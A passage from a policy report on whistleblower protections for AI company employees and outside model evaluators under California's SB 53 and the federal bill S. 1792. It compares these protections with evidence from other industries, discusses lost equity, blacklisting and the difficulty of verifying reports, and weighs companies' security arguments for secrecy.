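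The outside evaluator may be the person best able to judge whether she is right, but no US rule in the table protects her if she takes her concern to the evaluator. If the company had assigned her to brief the evaluator, she could answer a charge of leaking by showing that she was doing her job, but that would not give her a right to sue for retaliation. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators either, so a developer could end its contract with one that told the state about a danger.

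The Attorney General is the safest external recipient for a report, but may not be able to help. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its plans. The evaluator could do everything correctly and keep her job, and the company could still release the model on schedule. SB 53 would then have prevented retaliation and encouraged a report without reducing harm.

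An employee who talks to a reporter depends on her contract and her employer's restraint. Under Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement, its staff could criticise a release but not publish confidential test results.

### How this compares with what worked elsewhere

The evidence from other industries supports five features, and AI staff have a strong version of only one of them.

| Feature | Evidence elsewhere | What AI staff in California have |
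|---|---|---|
| Large penalties | Injuries fell more reliably under the court-made exception, which allows punitive damages, than under statutes | A $10,000 penalty for retaliation, plus possible damages from a lawsuit |
| Collective backing | The same exception worked mainly where workers had unions | Petitions and open letters, but hardly any union members |
| Income after dismissal | Safety complaints rose after states raised unemployment benefits | Benefits far below their usual pay, and no right to unvested shares |
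| An independent receiver | Reports rose when pilots, controllers and railroad workers could report without punishment | The Attorney General, who can receive reports but may lack the power or expertise to act |
| Limits on silencing contracts | Employees disclosed more after states restricted non-disclosure agreements | A ban on contracts that block protected reports |

The first row rests on the study by Johnson, Schwab and Koval, who could not show that employers retaliated less. The contract evidence is also about disclosure, not retaliation. Adopting these features would therefore be more likely to produce more warnings, and perhaps safer products, than to reduce retaliation by managers.

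Shares make the loss of income larger in AI than in most industries. Suppose an evaluator who earns $300,000 a year is dismissed with $1.2 million of shares due to vest over the next 12 months, and takes a year to find equivalent work. She loses $1.5 million. Under S. 1792, twice her lost salary would be $600,000, or 40% of her loss. A court might add the value of the shares as pay or compensation, but the bill does not mention shares, and she would have to wait for a judgment. A contract that let shares keep vesting after a disputed dismissal would help sooner.

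Only a few companies train the most advanced models, which makes informal blacklisting easier. S. 1792 would forbid blacklisting, but a rejected applicant can seldom prove it. Scarce skills offer some protection. Todor Markov was working for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic when he accused Sam Altman of lying to OpenAI's staff. A well-known researcher can probably find another job more easily than a nurse whose former hospital has reported her to a licensing body. A junior contractor who tests models for an agency has neither the reputation nor, in California, the legal protection.

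Secrecy also makes reports from AI company employees harder to check. Outsiders can inspect an unguarded machine or compare a bank account with a customer's signature, but they usually cannot examine an unreleased model. They depend on the employee's description, and the company can say that she misunderstood the result. Inspectors can visit a factory to check a complaint, but California has no equivalent inspectors for AI models. Protecting employees who report problems will do less to reduce harm until somebody can check what they report.

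### The companies' case on security

AI companies have a stronger argument for secrecy than most employers, because stolen weights or training methods could help a hostile government as well as a competitor. An employee who wrongly believes a release is dangerous could reveal information that cannot be made secret again. If a company had to excuse every good-faith disclosure, it would find it hard to punish a spy who claimed to be a whistleblower.

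This argument is strongest against a right to publish test results and weakest against reports to government. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report to another agency. S. 1792 protects only lawful acts, so it would not excuse someone who stole a model's weights. It would also improve security in one respect, because it protects employees who report that their company is vulnerable to theft.

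Outside evaluators are the hardest case because they need detailed information to be useful. One possible answer is in the House draft, which would require large developers to undergo audits by private organisations that the government has licensed. The auditors could refer breaches to the Attorney General. Employees could give these auditors confidential information with less risk than they could give it to a journalist or an informal contact, because the company would already have to open its records to the auditors. But the draft does not include the auditors among the people to whom an employee may safely report, and its audit rules would expire after three years.
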